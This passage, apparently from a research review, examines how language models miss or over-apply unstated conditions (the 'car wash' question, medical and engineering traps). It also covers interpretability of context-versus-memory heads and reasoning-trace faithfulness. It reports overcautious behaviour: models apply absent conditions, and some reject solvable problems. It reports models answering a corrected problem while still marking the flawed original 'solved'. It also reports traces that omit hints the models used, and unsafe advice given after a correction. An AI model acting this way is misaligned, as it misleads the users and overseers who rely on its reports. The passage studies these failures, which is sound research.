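| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that held, so it would get a perfect score on a one-sided test. But it still chose the cautious action in 18% of its answers when the condition no longer held, so its selectivity $S$ is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. For GPT-5.4, $S$ is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The gap between the two models is 8 points on the one-sided test and 21 points in selectivity. Among the ten models, GPT-5.4 ranks seventh on the one-sided test and ninth in selectivity.

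All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed present ones. So did the human raters, who applied absent conditions 9.8% of the time and missed present ones 3.5% of the time. The edited prompts may be partly responsible, because people and models may both become more cautious when a text reads oddly. Raters gave the versions without the condition average naturalness scores of 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the originals. The human scores are inflated because the same ratings were used to select the pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro's small lead over the raters is therefore, if anything, probably real, but a fresh group of people would give a better comparison.

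Most of the misses were in the 16 presence scenarios. The models' average $p_A$ was 0.73 on those and at least 0.92 in every other family. GPT-5.4 chose the required action in 47% of its answers to presence questions and in 100% of the rest. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no misses in any of the 16 scenarios. Over-application was more even across the five families, ranging from 19% to 28%.

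Adding an irrelevant clause, such as the one about the couch's cover, had almost no effect. Compared with such clauses, stating the deciding fact raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other models gained at most 7 points, but most of them had little room to improve. This is good evidence that the models that missed an unstated condition could use it once it was stated.

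Careful pairing can change which kind of error a model appears to make. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested an earlier set of 100 scenarios taken from HOB. When the condition was absent, GPT-OSS-120B did 19 points better on that set but 11 points worse on CORE-100. Someone trying to correct the model would have tried to fix opposite errors, depending on which test they used.

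#### Graders that enforce an absent condition

Researchers often use a second language model to grade free-form answers, and may give it a note about what each question tests. Li and colleagues checked how such notes affect grading, using 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. GPT-5.4 graded all 480 correctly when it saw only the question, the correct answer and the answer to be graded.

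The researchers then gave the grader the same note for both versions of a pair, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. It still correctly graded all 360 answers to prompts with the condition. Of the 120 answers to prompts without it, 96 were correct, but the grader marked 95 of those 96 wrong. An evaluation that relied on this grader would report an over-application rate of 99%, when the true rate was 20%. The grader was therefore over-applying the condition itself, even though it had been shown the correct answer.

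CORE-100's main scores avoid this problem by forcing a choice between two actions, which a simple program can score. This makes the test less realistic, because in an ordinary chat a model could give a reply that fits neither option. It could recommend walking but mention that the car has to come too, or ask what the person plans to do at the car wash.

### Other everyday conditions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) covers a wider range of errors with 100 questions in 20 categories. One question is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairs. A different category concerns broken devices. In one example, someone without an internet connection must choose between searching online for help and calling the provider.

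Of eight Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%. Questions about the physical presence of an object were among the hardest, with an average score of 40.0%, and GPT-4o got none of them right. Extended thinking raised the overall scores of both models that had it by about 3 points, but lowered scores in some categories.

The category results are fragile because each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which works out to three per question. If three is correct, each model's category score depends on 15 answers. BrainBench also has no human baseline, and Rapidata's 71.5% casts doubt on the assumption that any adult finds such questions trivial. BrainBench's agreement with HOB on presence conditions is still useful because Tang built the questions separately.

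Wu, Xue and colleagues tested a related error, which they call salience bias, in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026). Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that look like planning or arithmetic problems but cannot work. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, buying umbrellas to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. The numbers in a request can lead a model to start calculating, but to pass, it has to identify the flaw and not produce a plan that ignores it.

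Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the items, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models passed fewer than 30%. Pass rates fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose. These rates don't estimate how often the error happens in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected items to make a strong model fail.

SaliTrap also contains only impossible requests, so it cannot detect the over-application that CORE-100 found in every model. Adding versions with an ordinary spoon or a petrol car would show whether a model had responded to the flaw or would object to any request in that format.

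Models sometimes recognised the trap and helped anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of cases after recognising the trap, but that figure excludes the cases in which it recognised the trap and refused. Across all items, it recognised the trap and complied in 44.0% and passed in 27.1%. Recognising the trap clearly did not always lead to a refusal, but the 86.2% figure understates how often it did.

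The researchers then took the cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the planning task. The models gave an acceptable answer more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses common sense the models already have. The result supports this for the retested cases, but in those the models had already shown that they knew about the problem. It is much weaker evidence about answers that never mentioned the problem, which made up a large share of the failures for several models.

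### Newer models and a famous question

The car wash question has become a poor test of new models because their training data may include it, along with thousands of comments explaining the answer. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says the example no longer works because it has "been learned". Her colleague Chris Hay adds that the failures came mostly from smaller models or models with extended thinking switched off.

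Later results fit Hay's account better than Danilevsky's. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a May 2026 post by the blogger chorrocks, reported 51 runs of a similar question in consumer chat apps, 21 of which failed. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 gave the wrong answer with thinking off and the right one with it on. GPT-5.4 was wrong both ways. Claude Opus 4.7 passed, while Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three modes. Grok 4.3 failed in its default mode, after thinking for two seconds, and passed in its slowest mode, which took 23 seconds.

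Each setting got only one attempt, so any single result could be luck. With thinking off, the four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word. It looks like the four names shared one system or the reply was stored, so this shouldn't count as four separate failures. In a later comparison on Opper's site, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still chose walking, but both models are older than the question and could not have learned it in training.

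Exposure matters less in a paired test. A model that has memorised "drive to the car wash" will get the original question right, but it will also tend to choose driving when the errand no longer needs a car, which lowers its selectivity. Most of CORE-100's scenarios also don't involve car washes. Its scores, though, are for models available in July 2026, and several companies have since released much stronger ones.

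Some of those models have also been tested on a related task. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave 25 models a stack of invented letters, receipts and notes containing a logic puzzle and a rule about what to do with the solution. In one version of each item, the prompt states the question, and in another, the model has to work out the question itself. To succeed, a model must get every fact right and take the action the rule requires. Without a stated question, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 80.1% of items, GPT-6 Sol on 75.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22.0%.

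Claude Opus 5.5 recovered individual facts nearly as well as any other model, scoring 0.92 out of 1 overall. Eisner takes the contrast as evidence that finding the facts and acting on them are different skills, but the all-or-nothing scoring could produce much of that contrast. The puzzles have between 8 and 42 unknowns, and a model with an independent 92% chance of getting each of 20 facts right has only a 19% chance of getting them all right.

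The paired versions are better evidence that leaving something unstated still hurts performance. Most of the models lost between 9 and 37 percentage points when the prompt left out the question, though Grok-4.6 lost nothing and GPT-6 Sol did 14 points better. Even without the question, the documents contain the rule that determines the action, so these scores can't be treated as results on the car wash question. But they make it doubtful that the newest models share a single weakness in handling unstated information.

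## Competition between the default and the cue inside the network

A network may get an altered puzzle wrong because it never registered the changed word, or because it registered the word but still gave the familiar solution more weight. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network to tell them apart. Most have studied a simple stand-in for an override, a prompt that contradicts a memorised fact. In "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?", Paris is the default answer and the first sentence points to London. The correct answer depends on whether the user wants the model to go by the text or by the facts.

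### Reading and replacing internal states

At each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state at that position. Every layer of the network adds to this list:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the state after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m^{l}$ is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block adds. The MLP block processes each token separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, a final step turns the state at the last token into a score for every possible next token. The difference between two tokens' scores is the log-odds between them.

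Researchers can apply that final step early, for example to the state after layer 10, to get a rough reading of the answer at that point. They can also apply it to a single head's contribution to see how much the head changes the log-odds of London against Paris. The readings are least reliable in early layers.

*Activation patching* can show that an internal state affects the answer, which reading the state alone can't. The researcher runs two prompts that differ in one respect, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

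### From London to Paris in one model

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, traced this conflict through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers. They added an instruction to each prompt, either to ignore the context or to use only the context, and fine-tuned the model to follow it. The two versions of each prompt were otherwise identical, so any difference between the runs came from the instruction.

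The researchers patched only the attention heads' output at the last token. Copying this output from layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer from London to Paris, or from Paris to London. But when they switched the answer to London, London's probability stayed low in the intermediate readings until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to determine which source the model uses, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer from it. Neither source's answer transferred well without layer 24.

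Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the state after layer 16 that controls this choice. A direction $u$ is a list of numbers as long as the state $h$, scaled to length 1. The edit is

$$\tilde h = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

The term $u^\top h$ measures how far the state lies along $u$. The edit replaces that amount with a chosen value $c$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If a state measured 4 along $u$, setting $c$ to −6 would shift it by −10 along $u$.

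With the written instruction removed, setting $c$ to 6 made the model answer from the text, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. The model got both answers right for 83% of the pairs, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. In the ordinary chat version of the model, which had no training on this task, the same direction gave 73%, far more than written instructions did. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B have similar directions. This is strong evidence that a simple internal quantity can control the choice between text and memory.

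The direction is less promising as a remedy for overrides, because it worked better when the model could copy the answer from the text. In the arithmetic problems, for example, models did better when the prompt stated that (5 + 1)/2 is 7 than when it stated only that 5 + 1 is 8, which left the model to work out 4. Decisive cues usually leave the model to work out the answer too, because a statement that the parents have consented doesn't say what the doctor should do.

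The direction also sets how much the model relies on the prompt as a whole. In the car wash question, the short distance and the errand are both in the prompt, so relying more on the prompt would not by itself favour the errand.

### Heads that copy and heads that suppress copying

In an earlier paper, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for individual attention heads behind the choice. Using false statements about capital cities, they found some heads that consistently pushed towards the memorised city and others that pushed towards the one in the prompt. Larger models tended to prefer the memorised city.

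*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the false answer in 96% of them. The scores of the true and false answers both rose through the layers, and the false answer's score became higher after the fifth layer. Attention heads contributed more to this difference than MLP blocks did.

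Two heads in the last layers attended to the word "Google", the false answer, and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple", the true one. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five lowered its score further, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. Their effect resembles that of the head in Pythia that lowers the probability of a repeated name.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, divided the influential attention heads into memory heads, which recall a stored answer, and context heads, which retrieve one from the prompt. They blocked attention between chosen tokens and found that information about the question reached the last token first. The two kinds of head brought in competing answers in later layers. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of memorised answers from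 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

#### The 2025 replications

The two heads in GPT-2 might suppress only false statements, or they might suppress copying in general. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, distinguished between these explanations by putting the true answer in the prompt, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads targeted falsehoods, strengthening them here should not make the model's answer worse.

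Instead, true answers became steadily rarer. GPT-2 gave them less than 90% of the time when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also gave true answers less than 70% of the time at ten times the attention, and its other replies were mostly "the" or "also". The heads evidently suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true. Strengthening them would be a poor way to prevent overrides, because it could weaken a decisive cue as easily as a false claim.

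Some of the apparent recall was also copying from the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as with "Microsoft Office 2007". After the tenfold change, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts. It gave the true answer to only 23% of the others, and neither candidate to 45% of them.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), a second replication, found another problem with the prompts. Without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so in nearly half of them the true answer was not the model's default. The main results for GPT-2 and Pythia held up after the researchers removed those prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The computation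 may be spread over more heads in that model, or the method may miss the heads that matter.

Dotsinski and colleagues also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" For GPT-2, this made as much difference as changing the two heads:

| How the prompt ends | True answers, heads unchanged | True answers, attention multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the sentence | 5.0% | 46.2% |
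| Asks a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

The rows use somewhat different sets of facts, and the percentages count only replies that gave one of the two candidate answers. In the bottom-right cell, about a third of all replies gave neither. Even so, the left-hand column suggests that much of GPT-2's preference for the false answer came from a tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way. A decisive cue in a long description rarely benefits from such repetition.

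### Where a rare condition loses its influence

None of these experiments controlled how often the model had seen each fact in training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) did so in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, a study of knowledge overshadowing. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on sequences of random tokens. Each prompt had four shared tokens and one distinguishing token. At a ratio of 5 to 1, five distinguishing tokens led to the same common answer and a sixth led to a rare one.

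The researchers measured errors with the same relative rate used in the work on the overshadowing law. In many settings, this rate came close to 100% early in training and later fell to zero. Larger models started making the error sooner and recovered sooner, while larger datasets slowed the recovery.

Huang and colleagues attribute the early errors to rare prompts making up only a small share of the training loss at first. Once the model has learned the common prompts, that share grows and the error starts to fall. A higher ratio of common to rare prompts also shortened the period of error. This seems to conflict with the overshadowing law, but at a fixed dataset size a higher ratio leaves fewer rare prompts to learn.

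The researchers looked for where the rare condition lost its influence by tracing a circuit, a small set of connections between heads and MLP blocks that accounts for most of a behaviour. They compared a rare prompt with a common one and scored each connection by how much its activity differed between the two and how strongly that activity affected the preference for the rare answer. They then dropped the low-scoring connections.

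The distinguishing token is one of five, so an even split would give it 20% of a head's attention. Heads that gave it more than that appeared in the circuit as the error rate fell and disappeared as it rose. In one network, the rare answer overtook the common one at layer 5, where a head that attended strongly to the distinguishing token passed information to that layer's MLP block. In these models, overshadowing coincided with a shortage of heads that picked out the rare condition. The whole network changes during training, so this doesn't prove that the shortage caused the error.

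The researchers also tried to correct errors by running only the circuit. They fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on invented facts and give four examples in which the circuit switched from the common answer to the correct one. In one, the probability of the correct answer's first token rose from 7% to 51%, while that of the common answer fell from 92% to 2%. They give no overall success rate, and they chose the number of connections that most favoured the rare answer, which made success more likely. A useful control would be to run the same search for an arbitrary wrong answer.

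### When one bad example outweighs seven good ones

A network can also give a single unusual item too much weight. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four small Qwen and Llama models a few worked examples of an unnamed arithmetic operation and asked the models to apply it to new numbers. They then changed one example to follow a different operation, such as multiplication instead of addition.

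In this test and a similar one with invented words, the change lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy fell even with seven correct examples. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it used the operation from the bad example 81% of the time, so most of these errors were not random. Here the model should have followed the common pattern and ignored the exception, which is the reverse of an override.

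Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each operation in the network's internal states. With one bad example in the prompt, these classifiers detected both the correct and the wrong operation from the early and middle layers onwards, but intermediate readings of the answer showed little confidence in either until the late layers. The network had therefore represented the correct operation before it settled on an answer.

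Switching off five to ten selected heads improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 50% to about 55.5%. Switching off random heads usually made accuracy slightly worse. For Qwen3-4B, the gain from switching off selected heads was never more than 2%. These heads account for only part of the problem.

### When current models follow the prompt

Estimates of how often models believe a document over their own memory vary widely. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored a contrary document about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models accepted one about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such results conflict because researchers have compared three different situations, each with its own main predictor:

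- When a document appears on its own, the main predictor is how coherent and convincing it is.
- When a document contradicts an answer that the model has already given, the main predictor is how well the model knows the fact.
- When the prompt says which source to use, the main predictor is that instruction.

To test this account, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and showed them one-sentence documents with false answers. A smaller set of 100 questions tested the effect of instructions. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

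| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The last column appears to leave out replies that gave neither answer. Calculated the same way, DeepSeek's middle figure would be about 72%. When told to use only the document, all five models adopted its answer essentially every time.

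In the middle column, models were clearly less likely to follow the document when the subject was more popular. A regression used the natural logarithm of a subject's monthly Wikipedia views to predict whether a model would follow the document. Multiplying the views by about 2.7 lowered the odds by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. For Claude, it multiplied the odds by about 0.68. If Claude followed the document 90% of the time for one subject (odds of 9 to 1), it would do so about 86% of the time (odds of about 6.1 to 1) for a subject with 2.7 times as many views.

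The effect for Gemini is doubtful. Its rate hardly differed between obscure and famous subjects, and the result depended on how the analysis treated replies that gave neither answer. A pooled regression gives a slope of −0.92, far outside the range of −0.38 to −0.50 for the individual models. Using base-10 logarithms in the pooled regression and natural logarithms in the others would explain the difference, since a slope of −0.40 per natural-log unit equals −0.92 per tenfold increase, but the paper doesn't specify the base.

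Popularity may also partly reflect whether the model knew the answer. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so adopting a false answer often didn't mean giving up a true one. In an earlier experiment on facts that change over time, Marjanović and colleagues found that the rate of change predicted resistance better than popularity did. The new experiment also didn't vary the quality of the documents, so the support for the first predictor comes from older work.

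The experiment recorded only the models' replies, so it can't identify the internal mechanism that produced them. But most of these models readily accept a plain contrary statement when it stands alone, so a general reluctance to depart from memory is a weak explanation for overrides in those models.

### From contradicted facts to subtle cues

The conflict closest to an everyday cue involves pictures. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the" to two models that accept images. With the text alone, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. When the researchers added a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" became the more probable answer at 26%. The model had to find the deciding detail in the picture because the text didn't state it.

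Across 436 such pictures, attention heads tended to favour what the picture showed, while MLP blocks tended to favour what is normally true. These effects were strongest in the last layers. The 20 heads that most favoured the picture gave it about 60% of their attention, compared with under 30% for the 20 that most favoured common sense. Changing the attention of these heads shifted the answers towards either the picture or common sense. These results agree with the text experiments, which makes it more likely that late competition between heads is a general pattern, at least in models up to the size of Gemma3-12B, the larger of the two, which is still small by current standards.

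Applying this to the car wash question takes a further step, because there the default answer draws on the prompt and the correct one depends on stored knowledge. A network that relied more on its memory might do better if it recalled that a car wash needs a car, or worse if it recalled the usual advice about short trips. A sentence that contradicts a stored fact is also easier to use than most decisive cues, because it contains the word that answers the question.

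None of these experiments traced a circuit on paired everyday or medical prompts. Li and colleagues calculated the nearly constant shift in the car wash scores from output probabilities, which many different internal mechanisms could produce. An analysis of the internal features behind triage answers uses a more realistic task, but it belongs with the medical evidence.

Patching would suit Li and colleagues' pair of prompts, in which changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right action. A researcher could copy the internal state at "couch" into the same position in the lamp run, starting with the early layers, and then do the same at the last token. If the patch at "couch" changed the last token's state but hardly changed the answer, information about the load's weight would be reaching the end of the prompt but having less influence than the short distance. If the last token's state barely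 changed, the information would be failing to reach it. The two failures call for different remedies, and a researcher can't tell them apart from a wrong answer alone.

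## Cues that are noticed in written reasoning but not acted on

Many current models write at length before they answer, and this text, the *reasoning trace*, is much easier to examine than internal states. If a model recommends walking to the car wash, its trace may reveal whether it ever considered where the car would be. Three different failures lead to the same wrong answer:

| Failure | What the trace contains | Car wash example |
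|---|---|---|
| Missing cue | Nothing about the deciding fact | Compares fuel, time and exercise |
| Cue without effect | The deciding fact, then an answer that ignores it | Mentions that the car must be there, then recommends walking |
| Cue explained away | A reason to set the fact aside | Supposes that the car is already at the car wash |

A reader can tell these cases apart by finding the deciding fact in the reasoning and checking whether anything after it depends on it. Explaining the fact away can look like careful thinking, so the reader also has to check whether the prompt supports the explanation. In the car wash question, for example, a model might assume that the car is already at the car wash, which nothing in the prompt suggests.

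In *CausalT5k*, a test of causal reasoning, Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call the second failure a detection–correction gap. For example, a model might point out that a hidden common cause could explain a result but still conclude that the causal claim is probably true.

Models with similar scores can fail in different ways. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed between 27% and 28% of SaliTrap's impossible requests. But Wu and colleagues found that Gemini carried out the task without raising the problem in 49.4% of cases, compared with 28.6% for GLM, which more often recognised the problem and complied anyway. A reminder of the missing fact would probably help Gemini more than GLM.

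Correct answers also need to be checked for whether they mention the decisive cue. In one condition of *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash in 7 of 20 answers and chose driving, the correct answer, in 6, but only 2 answers did both. The count of mentions relied on matching set phrases, so it may have missed some.

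### Why a trace is imperfect evidence

A reasoning trace may not list everything that influenced the answer. Researchers test this by planting a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but when asked afterwards, they confirmed in 99.4% of the trials that they had seen it. Their confirmation shows that they can find the hint when asked directly, but not that they used it the first time. Still, a cue's absence from a trace is weak evidence that the model failed to read it.

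The final reply can differ from the trace as well. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a medical question on which the trace supported option B, but the reply chose D and justified it with a new explanation about diabetes and frequent urination. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models on flawed or unclear requests about images. GPT-4o identified the flaw 40.9% of the time in its reasoning but only 17.7% of the time in its final answer. Open models had little or no such gap because they struggled to identify the flaw at all.

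Steps that look important may also have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured which steps in a trace affected the answer, using 100 questions and Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one such step. With a hint, only 15% did, although the model still wrote out its reasoning. As with attention weights, only a test that changes the cue or step can show whether it affected the answer.

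### Impossible problems reported as solved

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) changed one value or assumption in each of 30 solvable mechanics problems to make the situation impossible. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The solvable version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, but in the flawed version the gauge shows the end 2.84 mm lower than before. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer.

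Fourteen models received both versions without any warning that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it used "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2.

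Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 flawed problems out of a combined 90. All 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected problem, usually by setting the gauge reading aside, and still reported the original as solved. An engineer who reads the whole reply would see the correction, but software that reads only the status would treat the original problem as solved. In five cases, the correction appeared in the prose but not in the structured answer.

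These 11 replies don't quite fit the description of a cue without effect, because the flaw changed the calculation but not the reported status. Eight of the 12 misses also came from the beam-and-gauge problems, where ignoring a faulty instrument is a natural thing to do. The older models made more basic errors:

- Claude Sonnet 5 checked the doubtful premise and drew the wrong conclusion in 14 of the 30 problems. In the beam example, it treated the downward reading as confirmation that the end had stayed in contact with the bed.
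- Claude Haiku 4.5 neither checked nor mentioned the flaw in 21.
- Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, and in 5 of those it gave numbers for the impossible situation.

AI raters made these classifications, and no human expert checked them. The raters also saw only the replies, so a model that never mentioned a flaw may have considered it in hidden reasoning.

The solvable versions help separate this error from a lack of skill. Counting only pairs whose solvable version the model got right, Opus 4.8 failed to reject 20 of 25 flawed problems, Opus 5 failed on 7 of 29 and Sonnet 5.5 on 2 of 28. These figures are defined much like trap rates, except that a miss counts even if the model doesn't repeat the answer to the solvable version.

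Yang and Wang also ran nine of the pairs with a prompt that warned models to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data, and offered the status "flawed" in place of "cannot solve". The number of flawed problems rejected, out of nine, rose from 3 to 9 for Opus 5, from 1 to 9 for Opus 4.8, and from 0 to 8 for Sonnet 5. But five models over-applied the warning and began to reject solvable problems too, up to three of the nine.

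A later test changed only the answer format. It offered "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but didn't tell the model to check anything. The table compares this with a fresh run of the original format:

| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Solvable problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
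| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new format probably made models check more, as well as giving them a better way to report flaws they had already noticed. Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses, so better reporting alone should have helped it much less than the format did. Three of the four models also solved fewer of the solvable problems with the new format, and Sonnet 5.5 did slightly worse overall.

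With the same prompt, Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but it rejected only 12 in the run in the table. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its results vary that much between runs.

### Corrections that leave the bad advice in place

An ordinary chat reply has no status field, so a model can correct a user's false assumption and then answer as if it were true. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where clinicians had responded by correcting a false assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In an example modelled on these, a woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to take out a splinter. She needs to see a doctor urgently. GPT-5 told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, which she had already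 said it was, and then explained how to remove it.

Sambara and colleagues scored replies to 100 of the questions on whether each reply corrected a false assumption and whether it also gave the information that depended on one.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Answered as if it were true | Answered as if true when given the list of false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
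| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |

The first two percentages for GPT-5 add up to 161, so at least 61 of its 100 replies did both. For Claude, the minimum is 38. Physicians looked closely at ten GPT-5 replies that included a correction, and in three of them the correction made up at most 5% of the text.

The last column is the clearest evidence that noticing the problem isn't enough. With the false assumptions listed in the prompt, Claude still gave the unsafe information for a third of the questions. However, the scoring is strict. Any instructions for removing the splinter counted against a reply, even if the reply also told the woman to go to the emergency department. The test also contains no questions with sound assumptions, so a model could score well by correcting the user every time. Both models date from 2025.

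### Does the answer come before the reasoning?

A fact that comes up in the reasoning may have little effect if the model already leans strongly towards an answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) looked for such a lean in Qwen3-8B, using the car wash question with a distance of 100 metres. Over 210 runs with five sets of instructions, the model recommended walking 194 times, driving (the correct answer) 10 times and neither 6 times. It answered correctly in 9 of the 105 runs with thinking mode on (about 9%) and 1 of the 105 with it off (about 1%).

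With thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, the rate of walking recommendations was at least 85% under every set of instructions. Jo's first attempt had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the rate fell as low as 45% under some instructions, which made thinking look more useful. But 35 of those runs contained no recommendation, and Jo found that the limit had cut off 31 of them mid-thought.

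In one trace, the model considered that the car might already be parked near the car wash, and then recommended walking without settling the question. Some of the instructions said the car was in the user's driveway, which rules out that possibility, but the model still recommended walking in at least 85% of those runs.

Jo then examined Qwen's internal states with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Jo asked it whether Qwen would recommend walking or driving. Given states from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 runs that ended in walking and 5 of the 6 that ended in driving. Given states from unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" only 4 times out of 23. Jo suggests that Qwen defaults to walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this default late in a run.

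This evidence is preliminary. At the start of the response, before any reasoning, the oracle answered "walk" for only 6 of the 16 walking runs, and the later rise was not statistically significant. So the experiment doesn't establish that the model had settled on walking before it reasoned. The unrelated prompts, on subjects such as philosophy and recipes, are also a weak control, because the oracle may have detected that the car wash question makes walking a likely topic. The same question with a car wash 100 kilometres away would be a better control.

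The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. When Jo asked it an open question about what the model would answer, it was right for only 2 of the 16 walking runs, even while the model was writing its recommendation. When Jo asked it to choose between "walk" and "drive", it was right for 11. Jo tested only one layer of one small model on one question.

Jo cites work by Cox and colleagues that makes an early lean toward an answer more plausible. They trained classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal state before the reasoning began. The classifiers did well on most tasks, and shifting the internal state in the direction the classifiers had identified flipped the answer in more than half of cases.

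### Moving a partial trace to a clean prompt

Researchers can also look for the point in a trace at which an influence takes hold. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, did this with misleading sentences, which a model should disregard. They took 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions and added one sentence after the options. It was either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option was correct. The table shows how often three models then chose that option:

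| Model | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

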